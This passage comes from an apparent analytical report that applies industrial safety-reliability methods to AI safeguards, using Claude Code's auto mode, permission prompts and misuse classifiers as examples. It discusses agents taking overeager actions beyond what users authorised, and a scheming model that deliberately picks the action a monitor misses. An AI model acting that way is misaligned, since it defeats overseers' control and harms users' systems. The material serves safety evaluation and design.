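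A safety audit in 1975 found that the plant needed this trip because the second separator's relief valve couldn't handle the gas. In 1980, a contractor studying the relief valves assumed the trip would work and recommended no changes. About two years later, somebody disconnected the trip from one of the two control valves. A handwritten note on a wiring plan described it as "disconnected temporarily". The other valve lost its trip in 1986, after a fire damaged it. A warning light for very low liquid level stayed on for months until its bulbs failed, and the operators regarded it as spurious.

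At about 1:30 a.m. on March 22, a high-temperature trip shut the hydrocracker down. The operators found no high temperature, judged the trip spurious and overrode it so that hydrogen could circulate again. They then brought the unit up to pressure and held it on standby without feeding in oil. Long standbys were rare, and the operator who took over the controls at 6:00 had never handled one. A badly adjusted chart pen showed a steady 10% when the true reading was zero.

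The evidence suggested that somebody opened one of the control valves by hand several times, although the operators denied doing anything that could explain the accident. Shortly before 7:00, the last of the liquid drained away and gas rushed into the second separator, which burst at about 50 bar. The valve should have closed by itself if its trip had been connected, although the investigators also found faults that may have disabled the level switches.

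An apparently spurious trip had put the plant into an unfamiliar state, and an old bypass had removed the automatic protection it then needed. It is less clear whether spurious trips had led to the bypass. The investigators suggested that people may have bypassed the trip because swirling liquid often set it off and disrupted production, because they thought it belonged to a turbine the refinery no longer used, or because operators wanted to drain the vessel completely. The Clean Hydrogen Partnership's accident database attributes the bypass to frequent spurious trips, while HSE's *The Hydrocracker Explosion and Fire at BP Oil, Grangemouth Refinery* says only that the trip was disconnected as part of a plant modification.

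### The altitude warning on Guam

The motive for the bypass is clearer in an aviation accident. On August 6, 1997, a Korean Air jet hit a hill about three miles from Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*. The airport's radar had a system that warned controllers when an aircraft was too low, but it produced so many nuisance alerts that staff had limited its coverage to a ring one nautical mile wide, 54 miles from the radar.

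According to NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), staff prepared the change in March 1993 as a temporary measure until somebody found a better solution. It took effect in February 1995. An inspection report noted the restriction that July, but it remained in place, and a software update in April 1996 carried it over.

FAA's *Findings* (2022) reproduces the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of the crash. The unrestricted warning system would have given a warning about 64 seconds before impact, early enough for the controllers to alert the crew and for the crew to avoid the hill. The board mainly blamed the crew's mistakes and listed the restricted warning system as a contributing cause.

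Seventeen days after the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) restored the system with adjusted settings. It still gave about 18 nuisance alarms a day. The agency could probably have made the same adjustment years earlier, but it was under little pressure to do so once the alerts had stopped.

Bypassing a safeguard doesn't always make much difference. Drillers switched off a rig's whole alarm system for almost all of the 14 hours before a fatal gas-well blowout in Oklahoma in 2018. CSB's *Gas Well Blowout and Fire at Pryor Trust Well 1H-9* (2019) calls nuisance alarms a plausible reason, though the actual reason is unknown. But most of the alarms would have been unrelated to the blowout, and the CSB concluded that the system wouldn't have warned the drillers effectively even if they had left it on.

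### How extra safety functions can add risk

An engineer who finds a new hazard can often add another safety function. Vaudrey and de Salis argue that this lowers the total risk only up to a point, after which more functions make the plant more dangerous. Each one adds spurious trips, which lead to more restarts and make people more tempted to bypass the safeguards. They give explosion suppressors as a typical example of equipment that people disable because it goes off for no reason.

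More functions also require more maintenance, so technicians may test each one less often. If they tested the 1oo2 design every two years instead of every year, its PFD would rise from 0.00053 to 0.0012, which is too high for safety integrity level (SIL) 3.

People may also start to rely on the safety functions. Operators filling a tank sometimes wait for the high-level trip to stop the flow, so a function intended for rare emergencies has to work every time they do this. In an emergency, alarms can overwhelm operators. Before an explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, an operator faced 275 alarms in less than 11 minutes.

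Vaudrey and de Salis illustrate the argument with a curve that isn't based on data, so an owner can't use it to find the right number of functions. But an owner can do a rough check of a single function. Suppose a hazard would cause an accident once in 1,000 years without a new function. The function can then prevent at most 0.001 accidents a year. If it trips spuriously 0.1 times a year, and one restart in 100 causes an equally serious accident, it also causes 0.001 accidents a year, so the plant is no safer. The same function would be well worth having against a hazard that would otherwise cause an accident every ten years.

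### Adding bypasses to the calculation

The PFD calculated earlier assumes that the safety function is switched on. If people bypass it for a share $b$ of the time, and its PFD is $p$ when it is on, the probability that it misses a demand is

$$P = (1-b)\,p + b$$

The first term covers demands that come while the function is on, and the second covers demands during a bypass, all of which the function misses. The chance of catching a demand is $(1-b)(1-p)$, because the function has to be switched on and working.

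The table applies the formula to the 1oo2 design.

| Time bypassed per year | Effective miss probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00053 | SIL 3 |
| 4 hours | 0.00099 | SIL 3 |
| 1 day | 0.0033 | SIL 2 |
| 1% of the year (88 hours) | 0.0105 | SIL 1 |
| 30 days | 0.083 | SIL 1 |

Bypassing the function 1% of the time makes it 20 times as likely to miss a demand and moves it from the SIL 3 range to the SIL 1 range. Better equipment would hardly help, because the function would still miss about 1% of demands even with a tenth of the original PFD.

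Much shorter bypasses can change the choice between designs. The 1oo2 design has only one more spurious trip than 2oo3 in about 12 years. It loses its advantage if these extra trips cause about 1.6 more hours of bypass a year, which is 19 hours per extra trip. Operators may well reconnect the function promptly nearly every time, but one month-long bypass for every 38 extra trips would be enough to make 2oo3 the safer design.

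The formula also assumes that demands are no more common during a bypass than at other times. This is doubtful if operators bypass the function mainly during startups. If demands are five times as common during a bypass, bypassing the function 1% of the time leaves it off for about 4.8% of demands, and the effective miss probability rises to 0.049. When the data allow it, $b$ should be the share of demands that come during a bypass, rather than the share of time.

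Other protection can reduce the effect. If an operator watches the pressure during the bypass and would catch nine demands out of ten, the second term becomes $0.1b$, and a 1% bypass gives an effective miss probability of only 0.0015. Vaudrey and de Salis cite a survey of 225 companies in which 43% assumed that an operator responding to an alarm reduces the risk tenfold, while 45% assumed a smaller reduction. At Grangemouth, the operators' attention was the only protection left against gas breaking through, and it failed to prevent it.

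A bypass raises the miss probability by $b(1-p)$. This increase is small when $p$ is close to one, because the safeguard would probably have missed the danger anyway. Switching off the Oklahoma alarms may have mattered little for this reason.

### How people treat a coding agent's permission prompts

Similar behaviour appears among users of Claude Code. Before auto mode, the usual safeguard was a prompt that asked the user to approve or reject an action. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the actions are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is reasonable. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them and only 3% of individual actions. Anthropic suspects that many people approve actions without reading them.

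Many users also avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Gusto, the payroll company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

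Anthropic also tested how well people review permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour was being measured. Each session took place in a test environment, and partway through, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran.

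The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers rejected about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's performance didn't change with session length.

Using both safeguards would have added little. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of them, or about 5%. If the two had failed independently, the testers should have caught about 16. The testers and auto mode seem to share some common-cause failures.

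Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the results supported a change it wanted to make. The testers weren't working in their own codebases, so a bad command couldn't damage anything they cared about. People may be more careful with their own files, although the 97% approval rate suggests that many aren't. But knowing they were being evaluated could have made the testers more careful than usual. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that it probably wouldn't disappear in a better study, but the exact figures may not apply to ordinary users.

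Data from real use show the same pattern. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and a model graded the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have had riskier work. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary session.

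### Applying the formula to an AI safeguard

For an AI agent, $p$ is the share of dangerous actions that the safeguard misses while it is on, and $b$ is the share of dangerous actions that occur while somebody is bypassing it. As a rough illustration, suppose a quarter of dangerous actions occur in sessions without permission checks, matching the share of sessions that start that way, and use the study's miss rates.

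| Safeguard | Missed when on | Missed with 25% bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 86% | 90% |
| Auto mode | 11% | 33% |

Developers lose more protection when people switch off a safeguard that works well. Bypassing auto mode would triple the share of dangerous actions missed, while bypassing manual approval makes little difference because tired or inattentive reviewers miss most dangerous commands anyway.

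The 25% is only a stand-in for $b$. The true figure would be lower if some people skip the checks only on an isolated machine where the agent can do little damage, and higher if others skip them for long jobs with access to important systems.

Approving a prompt without reading it is also a kind of bypass, and a developer who counted only sessions with the checks switched off would miss it. Assuming a careful reviewer would catch 90% of the dangerous commands in the study, the testers' overall result is what we would expect if they read about 15% of the prompts carefully and approved the rest.

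Bypassing can also reverse the ranking of two safeguards. Suppose a strict safeguard misses 1% of dangerous actions and a looser one misses 3%. The strict one blocks more harmless work, so people bypass it 5% of the time, compared with 1% for the looser one. The effective miss probabilities are

$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.0595$$

$$0.99 \times 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.0397$$

The looser safeguard is safer here and would remain so until people bypassed it about 3% of the time. When the looser safeguard is safer, a minimum usefulness requirement would also improve safety. But this result holds only if the strict safeguard's false blocks cause the additional bypasses.

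### What would show that false blocks cause bypasses

Anthropic's figures show that many people bypass permission prompts, but they aren't enough to estimate how often people will bypass the safeguard. A prompt interrupts the user even when the user approves the action, so it isn't quite the same as a false block. The figures also don't show how bypassing changes with the number of interruptions.

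Comparing users would be misleading. People who maintain servers probably trigger more false blocks than people who write documentation, and they may also have more unrelated reasons to skip the checks. The rates of false blocks and bypasses could therefore rise together even if neither affected the other.

A randomised trial would give the best evidence. The developer could assign users to two versions of a safeguard that catch dangerous actions equally well but have different false-block rates, and compare how often each group turns the safeguard off. If the group with more false blocks bypassed it more, that would be evidence that $b$ depends on the false-block rate. A trial with several false-block rates could also show whether bypassing rises steadily or jumps once people lose patience.

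Software updates could provide a simpler way to test whether fewer interruptions lead to fewer sessions without checks. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from August 14, 2026, but left it optional for large organisations at first, so researchers could compare the two groups before and after that date. But changing the default would itself affect what people choose, so a later update that reduced false blocks without changing any settings would be easier to interpret.

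The timing of bypasses would help too. If people often turn a safeguard off within minutes of a false block, and seldom after a similar stretch of work without one, the block is a likely cause. The developer should also record how long each bypass lasts, because even a rare bypass can have a large effect if nobody reverses it. At Grangemouth and on Guam, "temporary" changes remained in place for years.

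Suppose an agent takes 50,000 harmless actions a year for one user, and the safeguard blocks 0.4% of them, or 200. If one false block in 1,000 leads the user to switch the safeguard off for good, it has an 18% chance of being off by the end of the year and will be off for about 9% of the year on average. Halving the false blocks would reduce that average to about 5%.

If the trials found no link, the case for a usefulness minimum would have to rest mainly on the value of the work lost. A developer can also limit bypasses directly, for example by letting only an administrator turn the safeguard off. Claude Code already lets administrators set a default mode for their whole organisation. But people who can't turn a safeguard off may switch to a tool without it, and the developer's records won't show that kind of bypass.

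## Measuring false blocks and missed actions in deployed AI

The developer of an AI safeguard has no table of failure rates, so they have to measure the counterparts of the spurious trip rate (STR) and the probability of failure on demand (PFD). They run the safeguard on a sample of harmless actions and count how many it blocks, then run it on a sample of dangerous actions and count how many it lets through. Dangerous actions are rare and harder to collect than harmless ones, so the estimate of missed actions is usually much less certain.

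### Anthropic's test of auto mode

In March 2026, Anthropic published an evaluation of Claude Code's auto mode, which used three sets of actions:

- 10,000 real actions that Claude Code took while working for Anthropic's employees
- 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised
- 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to places where it shouldn't go

The table shows the results for the fast first stage alone and for both stages together.

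| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 0.4% is the counterpart of the STR, and the 17% and 5.7% are counterparts of the PFD for two kinds of danger.

Many actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode lets the agent read and search files without a check because reading and searching change nothing. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project unchecked, because the user can review those edits later. The classifier may check only a few hundred actions in a session of 1,000, so a developer who divided the false blocks by all 1,000 would report a much lower rate than one who divided by the checked actions.

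OpenAI's figures show how large this difference can be. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar safeguard for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In its illustration from internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within a restricted environment and needed no review. The safeguard reviewed the other 720 and denied seven, which is 0.07% of all actions but about 1% of those reviewed.

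### The second stage as a 2oo2 vote

Like any two-out-of-two (2oo2) vote, the two-stage check reduces false alarms and increases misses. The first stage flagged about 850 of the 10,000 harmless actions, and the second cleared about 810 of those, or roughly 95%. The second stage also cleared about 11% of the overeager actions that reached it.

Whether this is a good exchange depends on how common and how harmful the dangerous actions are. If there is one overeager action for every 10,000 harmless ones, the second stage avoids about 7,800 false blocks for each additional overeager action it lets through. That seems worthwhile if overeager actions typically delete a branch that somebody can restore, but not if they typically destroy a production database.

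The two stages are less independent than two pressure transmitters would be. They use the same model and input and differ only in the final instruction, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a pull request doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions to prevent this, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed its benefits.

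### How certain is the 17%?

A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means nine misses. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, gives a 95% interval of 9% to 30%. For 40 false blocks in 10,000 actions, the interval is narrower, at 0.29% to 0.54%. Both intervals assume that the actions are independent, but actions from the same session probably aren't, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. Anthropic would need about 600 overeager actions to measure the miss rate to within three percentage points.

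The first stage's 6.6% miss rate does not match a whole number of misses out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over repeated runs. Either way, the second stage added only five or six misses.

The interval also doesn't account for a possible bias in the sample. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and a classifier may be more likely to miss those too. The true miss rate could be higher than 17%, and a larger sample collected in the same way wouldn't correct the bias.

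Miss rates also vary with the kind of danger. Anthropic reported in August that Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, had tried auto mode on its own synthetic attacks. The miss rate was 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier. The miss rate in the tester study described earlier was 11%.

A test from outside the company gave much worse results. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 102 tasks in which the harm came from a program that the agent's command would run, so the command itself looked ordinary. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these tasks with auto mode and 71.6% when nothing checked the agent, a reduction of only about an eighth. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%, a reduction of about a quarter. Wu and colleagues used another company's model as the classifier, so the results don't describe the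 product exactly. The rate of harm also differs from the rate of missed actions, because some agents avoid the harm without any help from the safeguard.

An engineer can give a single probability of failure on demand (PFD) for a pressure-protection function because the demand is always high pressure. For an AI safeguard, a miss rate means little unless the developer specifies which dangerous actions it covers.

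### Deciding which blocks were false

Counting false blocks requires knowing which actions were harmless. Anthropic doesn't explain how it determined this for its 10,000 actions. If it assumed they were all harmless, some of the 40 blocks may have been correct, which would make the 0.4% false-block rate slightly too high.

OpenAI judged its safeguard against users' own decisions. The safeguard approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved. This is easy to measure, but users often approve actions without reading them, so the safeguard may have been right not to approve some of the remaining 0.9%.

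Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by building a "safe twin" for each of their 102 dangerous tasks. Each twin has the same request, files and command, but the command runs a harmless program, so any block of that command is a false block. Auto mode blocked it in four of the 102 twins, or 3.9%, with a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 9.7%. This is ten times the rate in Anthropic's test, but it is measured per task rather than per action. The twins were also meant to resemble dangerous work, so ordinary coding would probably cause fewer false blocks.

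Wu and colleagues also tested their own safeguard, which runs each command in an isolated environment and checks the effects before allowing them. It blocked one of the 102 twins, and harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks. On this benchmark, it was both safer and more useful than auto mode. However, the same researchers designed the benchmark and the safeguard, so the gap may be smaller on other tasks.

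### From actions to sessions

Users experience false blocks by the session. If the safeguard falsely blocks a share $f$ of harmless actions, and a session contains $n$ checked actions, the expected number of false blocks is $nf$. If the blocks are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^n$$

With auto mode's 0.4%, this gives:

| Checked actions in the session | Expected false blocks | Chance of at least one |
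|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 200 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 98% |

A per-action rate that seems negligible will affect most sessions of 200 checked actions. An uncertainty interval of 0.29% to 0.54% per action becomes 44% to 66% per session.

The formula assumes that false blocks occur independently. If they always came in pairs, a session of 200 actions would still average 0.8 false blocks, but the chance of at least one would fall from 55% to 33%. A developer should therefore measure the share of sessions with a false block directly from logs instead of relying on the formula.

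### Retries and the stopping rule

A false block usually leads to a retry rather than ending the session. In OpenAI's illustration, the agent found a safer route after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the 720 reviewed actions.

Auto mode hands over to a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The agent's second attempt will often resemble its first, so three false blocks in a row are probably more common than if false blocks were independent, when they would happen in about one in 80,000 sessions of 200 checked actions. If the safeguard falsely blocks each retry with probability $q$, a first false block leads to a handover with probability $q^2$, because two more blocks must follow.

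| Chance that a retry is also blocked | Sessions handed over |
|---|---|
| 0.4% (independent) | 0.001% |
| 10% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7% |
| 50% | 18% |

Anthropic hasn't published $q$, although it reports that the agent usually finds an alternative. A developer could easily measure $q$, which may matter as much as the false-block rate for long unattended jobs.

The limit of twenty blocks matters mainly in long sessions. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, false blocks alone would reach it after about 5,000 checked actions on average. With only the first stage, which blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, about a quarter of 200-action sessions would reach it. Because the limit is a fixed number, it becomes stricter as agents work for longer, a problem that a limit on blocks per thousand actions would avoid.

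Retries also add risk. If an overeager agent made three equally dangerous attempts, and the safeguard had a 17% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one got through would be 43%. The real chance should be lower, since auto mode tells the agent to find a safer approach rather than a way around the block. But a developer who raised the limit to reduce handovers would also give the agent more attempts.

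### What the usage data add

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports the earlier figure of 10% of Gusto sessions with a block, which a team there found by analysing its own transcripts from mid-May 2026 onwards. If blocks were independent and all of them were false, this would match a false-block rate of 0.4% per checked action only if a typical session had about 26 checked actions. That is possible, since one Gusto engineer works in bursts of about twenty minutes. The team could estimate how many blocks were false by reviewing a random sample of them.

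Users also choose which work to do in auto mode. Engineers at Gusto and the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck that they go back to checking actions by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure or reviews a colleague's code. The block rate in auto mode therefore leaves out some of the most sensitive work, where false blocks may be more common.

The finding that auto mode's users ship about 25% more pull requests has a similar problem, because programmers who already ship more may be more likely to turn it on. Suppose half of a company's programmers ship 12 pull requests a month and the other half ship 8, whichever mode they use. If 80% of the busier group and 25% of the other group turn on auto mode, its users will average 11.0 pull requests and everyone else 8.8, a gap of 25% even though auto mode has no effect on output.

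It would be better to compare the same people before and after they switched, or to randomly choose who gets the new mode first. Comparing current users will only get harder, because recent versions of Claude Code start terminal sessions in auto mode by default, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, so the people who still approve actions manually are increasingly those who chose to.

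### Anthropic's misuse classifiers

Anthropic also uses classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These guard against the user rather than the agent, but they can still block harmless requests. An early prototype refused so many harmless requests, and needed so much computing power, that it might have been impractical to deploy.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an improved version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported a refusal rate of 0.05% and about 1% extra computation. The new system was also harder to defeat in the company's tests, so the trade-off between safety and usefulness had improved.

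The improvement in refusals is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The 0.38 points were the increase in refusals over an unguarded model in a sample of 5,000 conversations. This was a difference of about 19 conversations and was not statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged during a one-month trial on real traffic, and it may include some correct refusals.

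Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, provide a fairer comparison of four systems on production traffic.

| System | Queries refused | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 3.5 |

By this measure, refusals fell by about a third between the earlier design and the final system, rather than by the 87% in Anthropic's summary. The final system refuses nearly 40% more queries than the two-stage version, but that is only 14 more in every 100,000. It also costs an eighth as much to run, so the choice is easy to defend. A graph of safety and refusals alone would not show this saving, which is the main improvement.

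A better frontier doesn't guarantee fewer false blocks, because the developer can use the gain for safety instead. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, with a wider margin than in any earlier launch. Fable 5.1 has fewer false blocks than Fable 5 had at launch, but Anthropic says the newer model's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

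*Claude's Benchmark Problems* allows a rough estimate of how much usefulness such blocks remove. On a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. On tasks that the safeguards diverted to the weaker Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. The combined rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. If Fable 5 would have passed the diverted tasks at its usual rate, the system kept about 96% of Fable 5's usefulness on this test. The true figure may be a little lower, because Opus 4.8 passed only 15.8% of the test as a whole, which suggests that the diverted tasks were easier than average.

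### Choosing a threshold from a false-block budget

Many safeguards give each action a score and block it if the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more dangerous actions but also blocks more harmless ones. One way to choose the threshold is to first decide how many false blocks are acceptable.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, state this as an optimisation problem. Leaving out their additional condition that the safeguard must act at the right time, it is

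$$\max_{\theta}\; P(\text{block} \mid \text{dangerous}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{block} \mid \text{harmless}) \le \alpha$$

where $\theta$ is the threshold and $\alpha$ is the false-block budget. This is also how the designer of the satellite-navigation monitor set the alert threshold from the false alerts that the continuity requirement allowed.

Suppose agents take 50,000 harmless actions a day that need checking, and the developer's staff can review 100 false alarms. The budget is then 0.2%. The developer runs the safeguard on a separate sample of 10,000 harmless actions and finds the threshold that 20 of them reach. The next step is to measure the misses at that threshold on a set of dangerous actions. The results might look like this:

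| Block at a score of | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 2% | 6% |
| 6 or more | 0.7% | 10% |
| 7 or more | 0.2% | 16% |
| 8 or more | 0.05% | 28% |

The budget leads to a threshold of 7 and a miss rate of 16%. If the safety requirement allows only 10%, no threshold meets both the budget and the safety requirement. The developer could lower the threshold to 6 and hire enough reviewers for 350 false alarms a day, or look for a better classifier.

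A false-block budget has to specify its unit, such as conversations, sessions or actions. Pramod and colleagues allow false alarms in up to 10% of harmless conversations. If a developer allowed false blocks in up to 10% of sessions with 200 checked actions each, the safeguard could falsely block only about 0.053% of actions, roughly an eighth of auto mode's rate.

The harmless sample should also resemble the work the safeguard will check. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the same systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. A developer with a limit of 0.1% could therefore have lowered the thresholds and caught more misuse. With a different sample, the systems could have exceeded the limit on Anthropic's traffic.

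Researchers often summarise a classifier with a single number instead, such as the F1 score, which combines the share of dangerous actions it catches with the share of its blocks that are correct. Pramod and colleagues avoid this score because it depends on how common dangerous actions are in the test. Auto mode blocks 0.4% of safe actions and misses 17% of dangerous ones. With those same rates, its F1 score would be about 0.91 if half of the actions were dangerous, but 0.04 if only one in 10,000 were, because 98% of its blocks would then be false.

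A limit on false blocks does not limit misses, so it suits safeguards whose misses are tolerable or that are backed by other protections. OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower detection rate from its automatic code reviewer to make the warnings more reliable, because people bypass safeguards that are slow or raise too many false alarms. With Fable 5, Anthropic thought a single miss in biology could be catastrophic, so it made sense to limit misses first and accept more false blocks.

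## Checking whether the comparison holds for an AI system

Engineers can rely on a calculated probability of failure on demand (PFD) and spurious trip rate (STR) because they know how transmitters and valves fail and have long records of how often they do. An AI model and its safeguards may fail in quite different ways.

Researchers disagree about how much of the method carries over to AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that advanced AI systems are safe, considers an equivalent of safety integrity levels (SILs) a promising research direction, despite long-standing reservations about SILs themselves. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that methods based on hardware failure rates don't suit AI, because nobody can quantify its new kinds of failure the way engineers have for control equipment.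 *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that many AI safeguards are too new to have a track record.

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, objects more simply that AI models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy, far short of what SILs require. The comparison is loose, because the railway levels limit hazards per hour, while accuracy is measured per decision and usually counts both kinds of error. But a checker that missed 1% of dangerous actions would only be on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and auto mode, which missed 17% of overeager actions, would not reach SIL 1.

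### Random failures and deliberate ones

A pressure transmitter's faults, such as drift, are unrelated to whether the pressure is about to rise, so the average probability that it is faulty is also the probability that it fails when it is needed.

This assumption already fits software poorly. Khlaaf explains that software failures are systematic, meaning that a fault causes the same failure whenever the right conditions arise, until someone changes the design. Safety standards therefore require more rigorous development methods for software at higher SILs. Khlaaf doubts that these methods are enough for AI, because the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns.

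Engineers can still calculate a failure probability for software if they know how people will use it. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes it as a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{PFD} = \sum_x p(x)\,m(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of demands of type $x$, and $m(x)$ is the share of those that the system misses. The weights $p(x)$ can matter more than the number of faults. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. A hundred such faults would together cause 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as one fault that causes a failure every five years.

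A misaligned model might choose when and how to misbehave, in which case these weights would no longer apply. Suppose a test contains 100 equally common types of dangerous action, and the safeguard always catches 99 of them and always misses the other. The average miss rate is 1%, which is a good forecast if a model makes all these mistakes equally often. But the average is not an upper bound, because the miss rate would be 100% if a model deliberately took only the action that the safeguard misses. Zhao makes the same point about attackers, who can adapt to the defences.

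Plants can also be attacked deliberately, and IEC 61511 doesn't try to include attacks in the PFD. Kenexis explains that hazard analysis has traditionally covered random failures of equipment and people. The standard's 2016 edition added clause 8.2.4, which requires a separate security risk assessment of the safety system. An AI developer can likewise report a miss rate for mistakes and assess deliberate misbehaviour separately. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers harm from scheming in a safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write code for its products.

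Handling deliberate attacks in a separate security assessment suits AI less well than it suits a plant. In a plant, that assessment supplements the analysis of ordinary failures. AI control exists mainly because the guarded model itself might be the adversary, so the attacks that the probability of failure on demand (PFD) excludes are the main concern.

Real incidents are also hard to sort into mistakes and deliberate misbehaviour. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may be pursuing a different goal or may have misunderstood the instructions. The researchers set their classifier to label unclear cases as ordinary mistakes, which helps avoid false alarms but could undercount deliberate misbehaviour.

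Anyone who receives a miss rate should first ask where the dangerous actions in the test came from. If they were all ordinary mistakes, the rate applies only to mistakes. The developer should also report the miss rate for each type of action separately, because the worst result is more informative than the average when a model can choose which type to take. The true miss rate could still be higher than the worst result, since the model might do something that nobody tested.

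Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found that 79% of 210 AI safety benchmarks rely mainly on pass or fail rates. They recommend calling these rates "observed frequencies" rather than probabilities, and adjusting them for how common each type of request is. For example, one older model answered 2.2% of harmful requests about self-harm. Such requests made up about 0.05% of real chatbot traffic, so roughly one query in 90,000 would get a harmful answer. The adjustment works because people's requests leave a record, but there is no such record for a model that has not yet misbehaved deliberately.

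### Whether stopping is safe

When the pressure-protection function closes a valve, the weaker piping is safe until somebody resets the system. An AI agent that stops halfway through a job may leave things worse than if it had never started. For example, it may have switched a website to a new database after copying only half of the customer records. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives a physical example, in which an immediate stop can be dangerous because a robot is supporting a person or holding a hazardous object.

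Handing the job to a weaker trusted model doesn't necessarily help. The trusted model has to finish a half-made change that it may not understand, and it might have done better doing the whole job from the start.

It may be possible to undo the agent's work instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint and, for each step that has already taken effect, runs a compensating action if one exists. This works for a payment, which can be refunded, but not for an email that a customer has already read.

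Restoring the agent correctly may not be enough either. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) found that a restored agent can resume with internal states and outside effects that never existed together before. For example, if the system restores an agent to a point before it made a payment, but the payment stands, the agent may pay again.

Process plants have a similar problem. Opening a hydrocracker's venting valve by mistake is hazardous, so engineers have to decide what the safe state is for each safety function. AI developers can do the same for each type of task. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) describes a clinical agent that tries to open the records of patients outside its clinician's care. The safeguard restricts the agent to summarising authorised charts and looking up medical guidelines, which keeps it somewhat useful. For the half-copied database, the safest response may be to let the agent finish copying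 under close supervision.

A developer can test this by interrupting the agent at random points in trial jobs and recording what it takes to finish or undo each one. The result belongs in the usefulness estimate. In the earlier formula, $U = 1 - d(1-r)$, the fallback's relative success $r$ is zero if the work stops without causing damage and negative if stopping leaves damage behind. If the safeguards stop 5% of harmless work, and each stop does as much damage as a finished job is worth, then $r$ is −1 and the remaining usefulness is 90% instead of 95%.

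### Whether AI checkers fail independently

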